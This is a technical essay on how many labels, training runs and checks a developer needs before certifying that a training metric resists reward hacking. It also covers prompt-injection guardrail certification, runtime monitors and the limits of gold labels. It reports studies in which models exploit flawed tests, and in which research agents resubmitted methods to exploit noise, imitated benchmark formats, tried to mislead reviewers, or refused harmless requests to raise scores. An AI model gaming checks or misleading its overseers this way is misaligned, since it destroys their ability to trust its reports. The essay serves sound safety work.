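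## How many gold labels, training runs and looks does a decision need?

Nine healthy stress tests are enough to set an alarm threshold with a 10% chance of a false alarm, but far too few to show that a metric is safe to train on. A developer has to plan how many outputs experts label at each checkpoint, how many training runs the stress test includes, and how many times someone looks at the results and may act on them. More of one can't make up for too little of another. For example, a developer who collects ten thousand labels on a single run will learn precisely how that run went, but almost nothing about how the next one will go.

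### Labels at each checkpoint

Suppose experts find 30% of a model's replies good, and the developer wants to notice if that share falls to 25%. The probability of detecting a real fall of a given size is called the test's power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts a comparison needs. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

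Here δ is the fall and V is the variance of the difference between the two scores. A difference due to chance exceeds 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, 5% of the time. If the true fall is 0.84 standard errors larger than this limit, the measured fall will exceed the limit 80% of the time.

A yes-or-no label with a 30% chance of "good" has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If the developer tests the two checkpoints on different prompts, the variances add up to 0.42, and the developer needs about 1,300 labels per checkpoint. Testing only for a fall, rather than for a change in either direction, reduces the number of labels by about a fifth.

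Using the same prompts at both checkpoints further reduces the number of labels needed. Some prompts are harder than others, and much of that variation cancels out when both models answer the same ones. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score. In the example, that variance is 0.21, which halves the number of labels.

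Two checkpoints from one run may be more alike than that. Only prompts on which the verdict changes are evidence of a difference, and V is roughly their share of all prompts. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this to explain why a 3.0-point gain from one change to a system was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from another on the same number of questions. Changes like the first altered the verdict on only 2.5% to 7.5% of questions.

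| Fall from 30% | Different prompts | Same prompts, Wang's rule | Same prompts, 15% of verdicts change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8,200 | 4,100 | 2,900 |
| 5 points | 1,300 | 660 | 470 |
| 10 points | 330 | 165 | 120 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes four times as many labels. In the medical rubric experiment by Yang and colleagues, the gold score fell from 31.2% to an average of 28.2%. Detecting that fall would take about 3,700 labels per checkpoint if each checkpoint were scored on different prompts. One capability check described later can detect only drops of about 11 to 13 points, so it can't rule out a 3-point decline.

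Averaging several replies to each prompt also reduces noise. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one reply per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. This is worth doing when a program grades the replies. When experts grade them, ten replies per prompt require ten times as many labels, and using those labels on ten times as many prompts instead would lower the detectable difference to about 4.2 points. The developer should therefore use expert labels on new prompts until there are no new prompts left.

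If experts have already labelled neighbouring checkpoints, those labels can be averaged without collecting more. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 programming problems. The difference was 1.7 standard errors when the comparison was paired by problem, and 3.5 when it also averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. As with the averaged readings discussed earlier, averaging means that training is stopped later.

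Related prompts give less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller describes a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Reaching the precision given by the naive calculation would take nine times as many questions. If each group has m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), 13 repetitions of each of 36 programming tasks gave factors between 2.4 and 12.4, so the 468 results gave as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones. For one model, the apparent effect was 27.6 points, but the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 points, so it neither established the effect nor ruled it out. For the sycophancy judge, ten rewordings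 of one question should count as one group.

### Failures too rare to appear

If a failure is rare, experts may find no examples of it at all. If a share π of outputs fail, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − π)^n. The 95% upper limit is the π that makes this chance 5%, which Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, write as

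π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If experts find no failures in 3,000 outputs, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. A single failure would raise the limit to 0.16%. Even at 0.1%, a chatbot that writes a million replies daily could produce 1,000 bad ones a day.

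*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 and also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for adverse effects. If experts recognise only half of the failures they read, the limit in the example doubles to 0.2%. The outputs also have to come from the model after optimization.

### Why the run is the unit

All the labels from one stress test depend on what happened in that run. If the model never found an exploit, all 3,000 of its replies may be clean, but it may still find one in the next run. A certificate depends on how often runs go wrong, so each run counts as one observation.

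The same formula applies, with runs in place of outputs.

| Stress-test runs, all clean | 95% upper limit on the chance that another run fails |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |

So a metric that fails almost half the time could still produce five clean runs. Meeting the 2% threshold for a cost ratio of 50 to 1 would take 149 runs without a failure. Carter and Woolson accept looser confidence levels in early drug trials because larger trials will follow. That reasoning doesn't justify looser levels for a certificate, which is often the last test before real training.

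A run should count as clean only if it applied enough optimization pressure. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small follow-up to work on preventing reward hacking, found no hacking in some runs, but it trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The paper notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that its software can produce different results from the same random seed. A single run is therefore weak evidence even about the settings it used.

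The limit also applies only to further runs of the same kind. Wang and colleagues built known biases into a judge and found that the same model exploited the judge's bias towards a certain tone on medical questions but not on a dataset of instructions. Five clean runs on the instructions would therefore not have ruled out exploitation on the medical questions.

Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic. To estimate a safety limit, they run a simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs. The highest of 59 results is above the 95th percentile of all possible results with 95% confidence, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) found that this estimate was 41% too high in a test case. They recommended using the fourth-highest of 153 results instead, which was 21% too high.

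For a metric, their recommendation would mean allowing up to three failures in 153 runs, which supports the same 5% limit on the failure rate as 59 runs without a failure. The larger test is much less likely to reject a good metric. If the true failure rate is 1%, requiring 59 clean runs would reject the metric 45% of the time, while allowing three failures in 153 would reject it 7% of the time. Requiring 149 clean runs, which supports a 2% limit, would reject it 78% of the time, even though its failure rate is half that limit.

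### What can stand in for more runs

Most developers can't do 149 training runs to test one metric. They can instead draw on earlier evidence, use more of the information from each run, or restrict training so that a failure is less likely or less harmful.

Earlier evidence enters through Bayes' rule. A simple version treats it as imaginary runs, a of which failed and b of which were clean. After n real clean runs, the probability that the next one fails is

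a / (a + b + n)

If the developer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, a and b are both 1, and 48 clean runs bring the probability down to 2%. This is fewer than the 149 needed for a 95% upper limit of 2%, because the cost threshold applies to the best estimate of the risk, which the formula gives. If earlier stress tests of similar judges provide as much evidence as one failure in 40 runs, ten clean runs are enough.

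This estimate assumes that the earlier tests are similar enough to be relevant. If they aren't, the probability after the same ten clean runs is 1/12, or 8%. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B went through identical training, but their rates of reward hacking on a separate programming benchmark were 38% and 17%. A developer who uses evidence from another model should therefore discount it heavily, for example by counting ten earlier runs as one or two.

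A stress test that goes past the gold peak measures where the peak is, not just whether the run passed, so shared structure between runs can reduce the number needed. Suppose five runs peak at 16, 18, 20, 22 and 25 nats. If the logarithms of the peaks follow a normal distribution, a standard prediction formula gives a 2% chance that the next run peaks before 11.3 nats. Five runs then support a budget of 11.3 nats that would otherwise take 149 runs. But this depends on the normal distribution, which five runs can't confirm, especially in the tail. A run where a different exploit appears at 4 nats would not belong to that distribution at all.

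If a training method limits how much more likely any reply can become, expert labels on the starting model's replies can replace training runs. Suppose the sycophancy judge might reward abusive replies, since they don't flatter anyone, and experts find none among 3,000 replies from the starting model. The starting rate is then below about 0.1%. If training can't make any reply more than ten times as likely, the rate afterwards is below 1% on the same kind of prompts, in every run, whatever exploit the model finds. Best-of-10 meets this condition. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty doesn't, so the argument can't be used for it, even though that is where it is most needed.

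Gold checkpoints during real training reduce the harm from a failure, so the requirement can be looser. If they make a false certificate only 10 times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold rises from 2% to 9%, and 32 clean runs are enough.

### Looking more than once

If a developer checks a healthy run for a decline 20 times, each at the 5% level, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Checks that all use the same starting measurement are not independent, so the chance is somewhat lower, but still far above 5%.

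The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. Twenty checks at 0.25% each have a combined false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even if the checks depend on each other, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs can't exceed the sum of their chances. In the sample-size formula, the correction replaces 1.96 with 3.02, so detecting a fall of 5 points takes about 2,500 labels per checkpoint instead of 1,300. The developer must fix the number of checks in advance, because adding one when the last result looks worrying breaks the guarantee.

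Other tests remain valid however often the developer looks and whenever they stop. They use e-values, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) traces to Vovk and Wang and to Grünwald and colleagues. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The developer starts at 1 and multiplies by a new e-value after each observation. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets repeatedly at fair odds and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) gives the general result, Ville's inequality. If a test rejects the hypothesis when the product first reaches 1/α, its chance of rejecting a true hypothesis is at most α under any stopping rule.

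For a worked case, suppose the developer wants to show that fewer than 5% of the chatbot's replies wrongly contradict the user, and expects the true rate to be about 1%. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, uses a likelihood-ratio rule that fits this case:

1. Start with evidence of 1.
2. For each acceptable reply, multiply by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042.
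3. For each wrong contradiction, multiply by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
4. Declare the rate to be below 5% when the evidence reaches 20.

If the true rate were exactly 5%, the average multiplier would be 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1.042, which is 1. If the rate were higher, the average would be below 1. The chance of wrongly reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, even if the developer recalculates after every label. The evidence reaches 20 after 73 replies with no wrong contradictions, 113 with one, and 153 with two. A fixed-size test would need 59 clean replies, so being able to check at any time takes 14 more labels when there are no wrong contradictions. If the true rate is 1%, the sequential test needs about 120 labels on average.

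The reversed rule can serve as an alarm during training. It now tests the hypothesis that the rate is at most 1%, so each wrong contradiction multiplies the evidence by 5 and each acceptable reply multiplies it by 0.96. If a chatbot starts the run at a 5% rate, the alarm takes at most about 110 labels on average. But a long period at a low rate builds up evidence in the model's favour, which delays the alarm if the rate later rises. If it rises from 1% to 5% after 1,000 labels, the alarm typically takes about 700 more. The developer can avoid this delay by restarting the evidence at 1 for each of 20 checkpoints and raising the alarm when the evidence reaches 400 instead of 20, which is the Bonferroni correction in another form. A checkpoint with a 5% rate then triggers the alarm after at most about 185 labels on average.

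The same idea gives a confidence sequence, a range for the true score that the developer updates as labels arrive. With 95% probability, every range in the sequence contains the true score. The developer can stop labelling as soon as the whole range lies above or below the required level. Both *CELEUS* (2026) and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) build confidence sequences for language-model evaluation this way.

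None of these methods makes related observations independent. Singh treats a complete episode as the unit, because extra tokens or video frames from one episode aren't extra trials. A developer who labels five replies from the same conversation should likewise update the evidence only once. The rule can also apply to training runs, with one update per run.

### Keeping certification data out of the search

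Trying many metrics increases the risk of error just as repeated looks do. If a developer tests each of 20 harmful versions of a judge at the 5% level, at least one is likely to pass. The problem gets worse if the developer rewrites a judge after seeing which labelled replies it got wrong, since the next version may succeed only on those replies.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, show how to separate the search from the test. Their guardrail is a language model that reads a text and either blocks or allows it, and the developer can change only its instructions. The aim is to allow as many harmless texts as possible while missing no more than a chosen share of attacks. Their first method, certified prompt search, has four steps:

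1. Split the labelled texts at random, with 20% for writing instructions, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test.
2. Generate 20 candidate sets of instructions from the first part alone.
3. On the certification part, calculate an upper confidence bound on each candidate's rate of missed attacks. To keep the total error at 10%, each bound may be wrong only 0.5% of the time.
4. Discard every candidate whose bound exceeds the target, and choose the remaining one that allows the most harmless texts. If none remain, certify nothing.

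The bound is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which extends the earlier zero-failure formula to any number of failures. The smaller of the two prompt-injection datasets had 149 attacks for certification. To show a missed-attack rate below 10%, a candidate could miss at most five of these, or 3.4%. Without the correction for 20 candidates, it could have missed nine. The larger dataset had 903 attacks, and with the correction a candidate could miss about 67, or 7.4%. More certification data therefore allows good but not exceptional candidates to pass.

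Certified prompt search certified no candidate in four of 12 prompt-injection settings. In the other eight, the missed-attack rate in the final test was always within the target. A second method, CRISP, uses certification results to write better instructions, but receives them only through a procedure that limits how much information each query reveals. It certified a candidate in all 12 settings. When Jawad and colleagues repeated CRISP on 50 random splits of the larger dataset, with a target of 20%, it issued 49 certificates, and all held in the final test. The missed-attack rate averaged only 9%, which shows how conservative the bounds are.

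For safety metrics, a developer would write the candidate judges using one set of prompts and run stress tests on another. If there are 20 candidates and the permitted error is 5%, each candidate needs 117 runs without a failure to show a failure rate below 5%, only about double the 59 needed for a single candidate. This correction protects against certifying a judge whose failure rate is too high, but the winner's measured score will still tend to overstate its performance.

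A certified guardrail can still be an unsafe training signal, because the certificate covers attacks drawn at random from the same source as the data, while training searches for inputs that the judge gets wrong. Jawad and colleagues tested something similar, which they present as a robustness check outside the certificate, by letting an attacker try many variants of each attack. Instructions from one ordinary optimizer missed 37% of single attacks, but when the attacker had 40 tries, at least one variant got through for 80% of attacks. With the strictest CRISP instructions, at most 7% of attacks got through, even with 100 tries. This result is encouraging, but the test used only 30 attacks, so the 95% upper limit is about 20%.

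The permitted error is also easy to mistake for the share of certificates that are wrong. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use 200 labels to certify that at most a quarter of the examples selected for training a robot are unsafe. Their guarantee limits the chance that the procedure issues a certificate and more than a quarter of the selected examples are unsafe. They point out that the chance of a violation given a certificate can be much higher when certificates are rare. Suppose a developer tests 90 harmful metrics and 10 safe ones, and each harmful metric has a 5% chance of passing while each safe one has an 80% chance. On average, 4.5 harmful metrics and 8 safe ones pass, so 36% of the certificates are false.

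Haroon and Fleming certify the training data, not the trained robot. Their procedure issued certificates on four of 15 tasks. The trained policies stayed within their safety limits on 12 tasks, including eight where the procedure had refused a certificate. A refusal therefore meant only that the labels couldn't establish the claim about the data.

### Behaviour after the certificate

A certificate of this kind bounds the failure rate only under the conditions of the assessment. Singh considered someone who interferes with a system only after it is certified. The assessment then gives the same results as it would for a healthy system. No test or sample size can distinguish the two, so the assessor can't refuse to certify the first without also refusing healthy systems.

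More trials strengthen the claim about the assessment period, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the difference to be excluded. With a reference failure rate of 45%, ruling out a rate one percentage point higher would take about 23,000 trials on average at Singh's error levels, compared with the 40 trials his experiments allowed.

Continued observation is more useful than a larger initial sample. Singh proposes a monitor that keeps testing after certification, using the same kind of accumulating evidence, and permanently stops the system when the evidence crosses a limit. Failures above the reference rate then grow no faster than about the square root of the number of trials. In tests with software agents on simulated banking tasks, the monitor reduced security violations from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 tasks, partly because the agents completed only about 12 tasks on average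 before it stopped them. It raised no alarms in 48 runs without interference, which puts the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate at about 6%.

For a training metric, gold checkpoints during the real run can replace this monitor, as long as the model can't predict which of its replies the experts will label.

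## Does a pass still hold under stronger optimization?

A hundred clean runs of a stress test are evidence about the next run of the same test, but real training usually differs from the test. The developer may switch from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, choose a larger model or train for longer, and each of these changes can put more optimization pressure on the metric. A certificate should therefore cover only the optimizer, model and duration tested, unless there is evidence that a pass carries over to others.

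### From best-of-n to reinforcement learning

Best-of-n is the easiest test to run, but it can't apply much optimization pressure. It reaches about 6 nats with 1,000 replies per prompt and about 10 with 60,000. To reach 20 nats, where gold performance peaks in the worked reinforcement learning example, the chatbot would need to write 1.3 billion replies to every prompt. Ono and colleagues saw a peak near 100 nats, far beyond what best-of-n can reach.

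A best-of-1,000 test doesn't cover the first 6 nats of a reinforcement learning run, because the two methods can change the replies differently at the same KL divergence. Suppose one in a million of the starting chatbot's replies exploits the sycophancy judge and gets its top score. Best-of-1,000, which has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats, selects such a reply about once in 1,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning with the same divergence could raise the exploit to 48% of replies if all of the divergence came from this one change. Divergence can also leave safety unchanged. If the chatbot learns to open every reply with a phrase it previously used once in 1,000 replies, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats, but the judge's scores and the expert labels may stay the same. Gao and colleagues mention both possibilities and advise against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods.

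The metric's own score is a somewhat better common scale, but using it would still not reveal this exploit. If the judge's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, best-of-1,000 sampling raises the average from 50 to 99.9. A chatbot that uses the exploit in 48% of its replies and otherwise behaves as before averages 74, well within the tested range.

Experiments with reward models also show that success under best-of-n poorly predicts success in reinforcement learning. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark that mostly measures how often a reward model picks the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven other tasks. They also used 17 reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. Reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 all led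 to about the same performance. Some of the highest scorers led to much worse performance because they came from a different base model than the model being trained.

Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, so their results would not show a collapse later in a run. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a good reward model rather than the finished model. A model built from that recipe would still need its own stress test. Benchmarks can also fail to predict the results of light optimization. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests replies tailored to individual users, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and later results was only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning.

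### Sudden failures in more capable models

More capable models can find exploits that weaker ones miss. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of them the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at some size.

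The on-ramp exploit described earlier was one abrupt change. Small networks let their car merge onto the highway, and only large networks learned to stop it on the ramp. A developer who tested only small networks would have had little warning of the exploit. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends can't catch every failure.

Another experiment gave the driving agent finer control over its acceleration. The proxy reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell. A developer who gives a model more precise controls or new tools can therefore make a metric unsafe to train on with little change in the score.

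A proxy can pass one stress test and fail another. In the Atari game Riverraid, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. In a comparison based mainly on model size, it is listed among the four proxies that caused no fall in the true reward. But when the agent trained on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

These were small agents with hand-built rewards, so the results can't show how often language models fail abruptly. Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes and found almost the same gold peak for both, but abrupt failure could still begin at a size larger than the two they tested.

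### Longer runs and changed metrics

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports newer evidence from a 14-billion-parameter language model trained on programming problems. The metric was an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes, and the gold measurement was the complete set. The share of tests the model passed climbed to 86% on the metric. On the gold measurement, it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. A stress test that ended at step 100 would have shown both measurements rising together.

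Some signs of trouble appeared before the model began cheating often. Beigi and colleagues showed it fixed solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how the tests might be exploited. Other language models graded the answers. Checkpoints that answered well but rarely cheated became frequent cheaters later in training. A developer could ask similar questions at the end of a clean stress test and treat good answers as a reason not to certify a longer run.

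The same experiments show why a certificate can't carry over to a repaired metric. When the researchers closed some loopholes, the model moved to those that remained. When they switched the reward to the gold measurement, the model largely stopped cheating, but it could still explain how to cheat and quickly started again when the flawed tests returned. A certificate based on a fresh model therefore doesn't cover one that has already learned to exploit a similar reward.

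Retraining a metric on more data can also change the result in an unexpected direction. In Khalaf and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, over-optimization was more visible in reward models trained on less data. But with a large training set, gold performance sometimes fell as soon as selection began.

### Searching over training methods

Developers can also optimize a metric without using it as a reward, by trying many training methods and keeping those that score best. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) describes a search of this kind. AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

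For each failure, the search worked as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing literature.
2. Five other agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it.
3. A monitor checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or outputs from a stronger model.
4. The approved method trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about 30 minutes.
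5. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and posted it to a shared leaderboard.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. A method scored zero if it made no improvement on one or more benchmarks, so the agents couldn't succeed by exploiting just one.

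Chen and colleagues kept two other measurements away from the search. One was a benchmark, hidden from the agents, that the researchers used to choose among the leading methods. The other, used as the final test, was Petri, an audit in which one language model invents new scenarios and talks to the trained model. A language-model judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Nobody used Petri to select methods, so it served as the gold measurement.

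The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. In the audits, the chosen methods beat the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. They still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

This is good evidence that a suite of varied benchmarks can withstand a search of about 160 methods per failure. Chen and colleagues applied finished methods to larger models without repeating the search, so those results show that the training methods transfer, but not that the benchmarks would withstand a stronger search. The study also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

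### Searching on a single benchmark

The results were much worse when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two benchmarks the team never saw, it widened the gap by 11.9% on one and closed 2.0% of it on the other. Under the usual scoring, the method would have received zero.

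The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the hidden benchmark, so a developer who relied on that benchmark alone would have approved the method. An independent test can share a weakness with the metric by chance, so a developer should use several tests that differ in format and source.

In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, each of three teams of eight agents worked on a different benchmark. They trained and scored 453 methods, of which 405 passed the checks on capability and on refusing harmless requests. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the three benchmarks. On the scores that the teams hadn't optimized, the average change for each team's winning method was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, with one score rising and two falling. This average mixes safety with helpfulness,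 because one of the scores measured willingness to answer harmless questions.

Refusing more often was the easiest way to raise a single score. To pass the check for excessive refusals, a model had to answer at least 58% of harmless requests. On two of the three benchmarks, methods that failed this check closed 80.1% and 95.2% of the gap, while methods that passed closed 28.6% and 43.1%. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

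### How much the search improved the audit

For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard.

| Method | Audit score, deception | Audit score, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the winning method improved the model by 6.6 points and the median method by 6.2. On deception, the winner did no better than the median. A method at the bottom of the leaderboard had a positive benchmark score, but in the audit it made the model more deceptive than it was without training.

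If this pattern is general, choosing the best method is only slightly safer than choosing a typical one, so a developer could limit the search without losing much safety. But Chen and colleagues warn that four methods on two failures can't establish that it is. Higher benchmark scores may stop improving audit results past some point, or the small models may already be about as safe as 30 minutes of training can make them. The gains may also continue slowly and only look flat on a linear scale. None of the audited winners was clearly worse than the median method, so the study didn't find a gold peak either.

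### Limits that the search pushes against

A certificate may require that training leaves the model's other abilities intact. Chen and colleagues checked for this, but their check could miss large losses. They compared 95% confidence intervals for scores on three capability tests before and after training, and rejected a method only if the later interval was entirely below the earlier one. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass.

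The check passed all ten reported methods even though instruction-following scores fell for every one, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. If training had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times, or somewhat more often because several methods share a starting model. A paired comparison on the same 200 prompts would typically flag a drop of about 6 points and would have caught all five of the larger drops.

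When a search selects the highest score that satisfies a limit, it can favor submissions that barely satisfy it, even if the limit is precise. Chen and colleagues ran two week-long searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using the Petri audit itself as the score. This made the audit the metric under test, so it could no longer serve as an independent gold measurement. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.02, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed scored 21.61, and every submission between the two failed the same check. The winner passed with no margin to three decimal places, and on the larger model the margin was 0.001. A developer should therefore check the winner against these limits again on fresh prompts.

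The number of attempts also needs a limit. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. Ten imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer, with some overlap between the groups. Only one flagged method, a lucky repeat, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers reported none of them as a winner. They acknowledge that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Repeated submissions should count towards the limit even when the agent doesn't intend to cheat.

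### What the certificate should state

Each way in which a pass can fail to carry over gives the certificate a condition to record and an event that ends it.

| Condition | What to record | What requires a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Algorithm, main settings, and how many methods or settings the team may try | A different algorithm, or a search run by AI agents |
| Model | Starting checkpoint, size, tools and earlier training | A larger model, new tools, or earlier training on an exploitable reward |
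| Budget | Limits on KL divergence and training steps | Any plan to exceed either limit |
| Metric version | Exact model or weights, input template and scoring rules | Retraining, a closed loophole or a reworded template |
| Training data | Types of prompt and their proportions | A new type of prompt |

For the sycophancy judge, a certificate might allow one reinforcement learning algorithm to train one 8-billion-parameter checkpoint on the tested mix of prompts, up to 10 nats or 2,000 steps, whichever comes first. It would specify the judge's exact version and allow three choices of learning rate. It wouldn't cover training a 30-billion-parameter chatbot, even if that run stayed below 10 nats.

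To cover a wide range of uses, the developer needs measurements across that range. A test at 10 nats doesn't necessarily cover a run that stops at 3, because gold performance can fall at first and recover later, so the gold measurements should start well below the budget. For model size, the developer should test the largest model it plans to train, and some smaller ones if it wants to cover those too. Testing small models and extrapolating upwards is riskier, since a failure may appear only above a certain size.

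A new test can reuse some of the evidence from the old one. Suppose 149 clean runs supported the original certificate, and after a small change to the judge, the developer decides to count each old run as a tenth of a new one. The old runs then count as about 15 new ones. The simple Bayesian rule described earlier requires 48 clean runs for a 2% threshold, so the developer needs 33 more. The weight given to old runs is a matter of judgment, and it should be close to zero if the change is a new optimizer or a much larger model.

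The developer should also end the certificate if anyone discovers an exploit that the stress tests missed, or if a gold checkpoint shows a decline before the budget is reached. Either shows that the tests didn't represent real training. A fixed expiry date is useful mainly for changes that nobody reports. For example, if the judge runs on another company's model, that company may update the model without notice. Before each run, the developer can score a stored set of replies with the judge and compare the results to the original scores. Any difference beyond the judge's normal variation means the certified version is no longer in use.

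## What if the gold measurement is itself unreliable?

Every rule so far depends on gold labels that are at least roughly right. The labels can be wrong before any optimization, for example because the experts don't know enough to judge the answers. They can also become less accurate as training changes the outputs, which is worse because the error then grows with optimization pressure. Even with accurate labels, a developer can get a misleading score by using the same set to choose among many candidates and to score the winner.

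### Which safety properties have a right answer

The common kinds of gold measurement have different weaknesses.

| Gold measurement | Main source of error | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Often has the same blind spots as the metric | Cheap curves over many levels of pressure |
| Language-model judge | Gives flaws too little weight, and optimized outputs can mislead it | Failures that a precise question can define |
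| Human experts | Limited time and knowledge | Outputs short enough to check fully |
| Simulator state or program tests | Covers only what the simulator or tests record | Physical outcomes and code |

Some safety properties have a ground truth that a gold measurement can match. Sycophancy does if the developer defines it narrowly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it as agreeing with a false view that the prompt implies. If the developer writes such prompts about questions with known answers, experts only have to judge whether the reply agrees with the false view. A chatbot that always contradicts the user would get a perfect score on these prompts, so the developer also needs prompts in which the user is right.

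Ground truth also exists for whether a robot opened the correct drawer, which the simulator records, and for whether an agent obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page, which the agent's logs record. Harmlessness, however, depends on a standard that people choose, so experts can at best apply that standard consistently. Deception is even harder to measure, because a false statement is deceptive only if the model has some internal representation of the truth, and nobody can yet read that reliably.

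### Errors present from the start

Let θ be the true share of good replies, q₁ the chance that the gold judge accepts a good reply, and q₀ the chance that it rejects a bad one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the share of replies that the judge accepts:

p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

If the judge correctly labels 90% of good replies (q₁) and 80% of bad ones (q₀), a true improvement from 60% to 70% good replies is measured as a rise from 62% to 69%. The judge's errors shrink every difference by the same factor, q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0.7 here. If the error rates stay constant, the gold peak therefore stays in the same place but is harder to detect. The developer needs about twice as many labels to detect the same true change, since 1/0.7² is 2.04.

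*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reverses the formula to recover the true share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The developer estimates q₀ and q₁ from a calibration set of replies that have both the judge's verdict and a more reliable label. The correction matters most for rare failures. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures but flags 5% of good replies. If the true failure rate triples from 1% to 3%, the share of replies the judge flags rises only from 5.9% to 7.6%.

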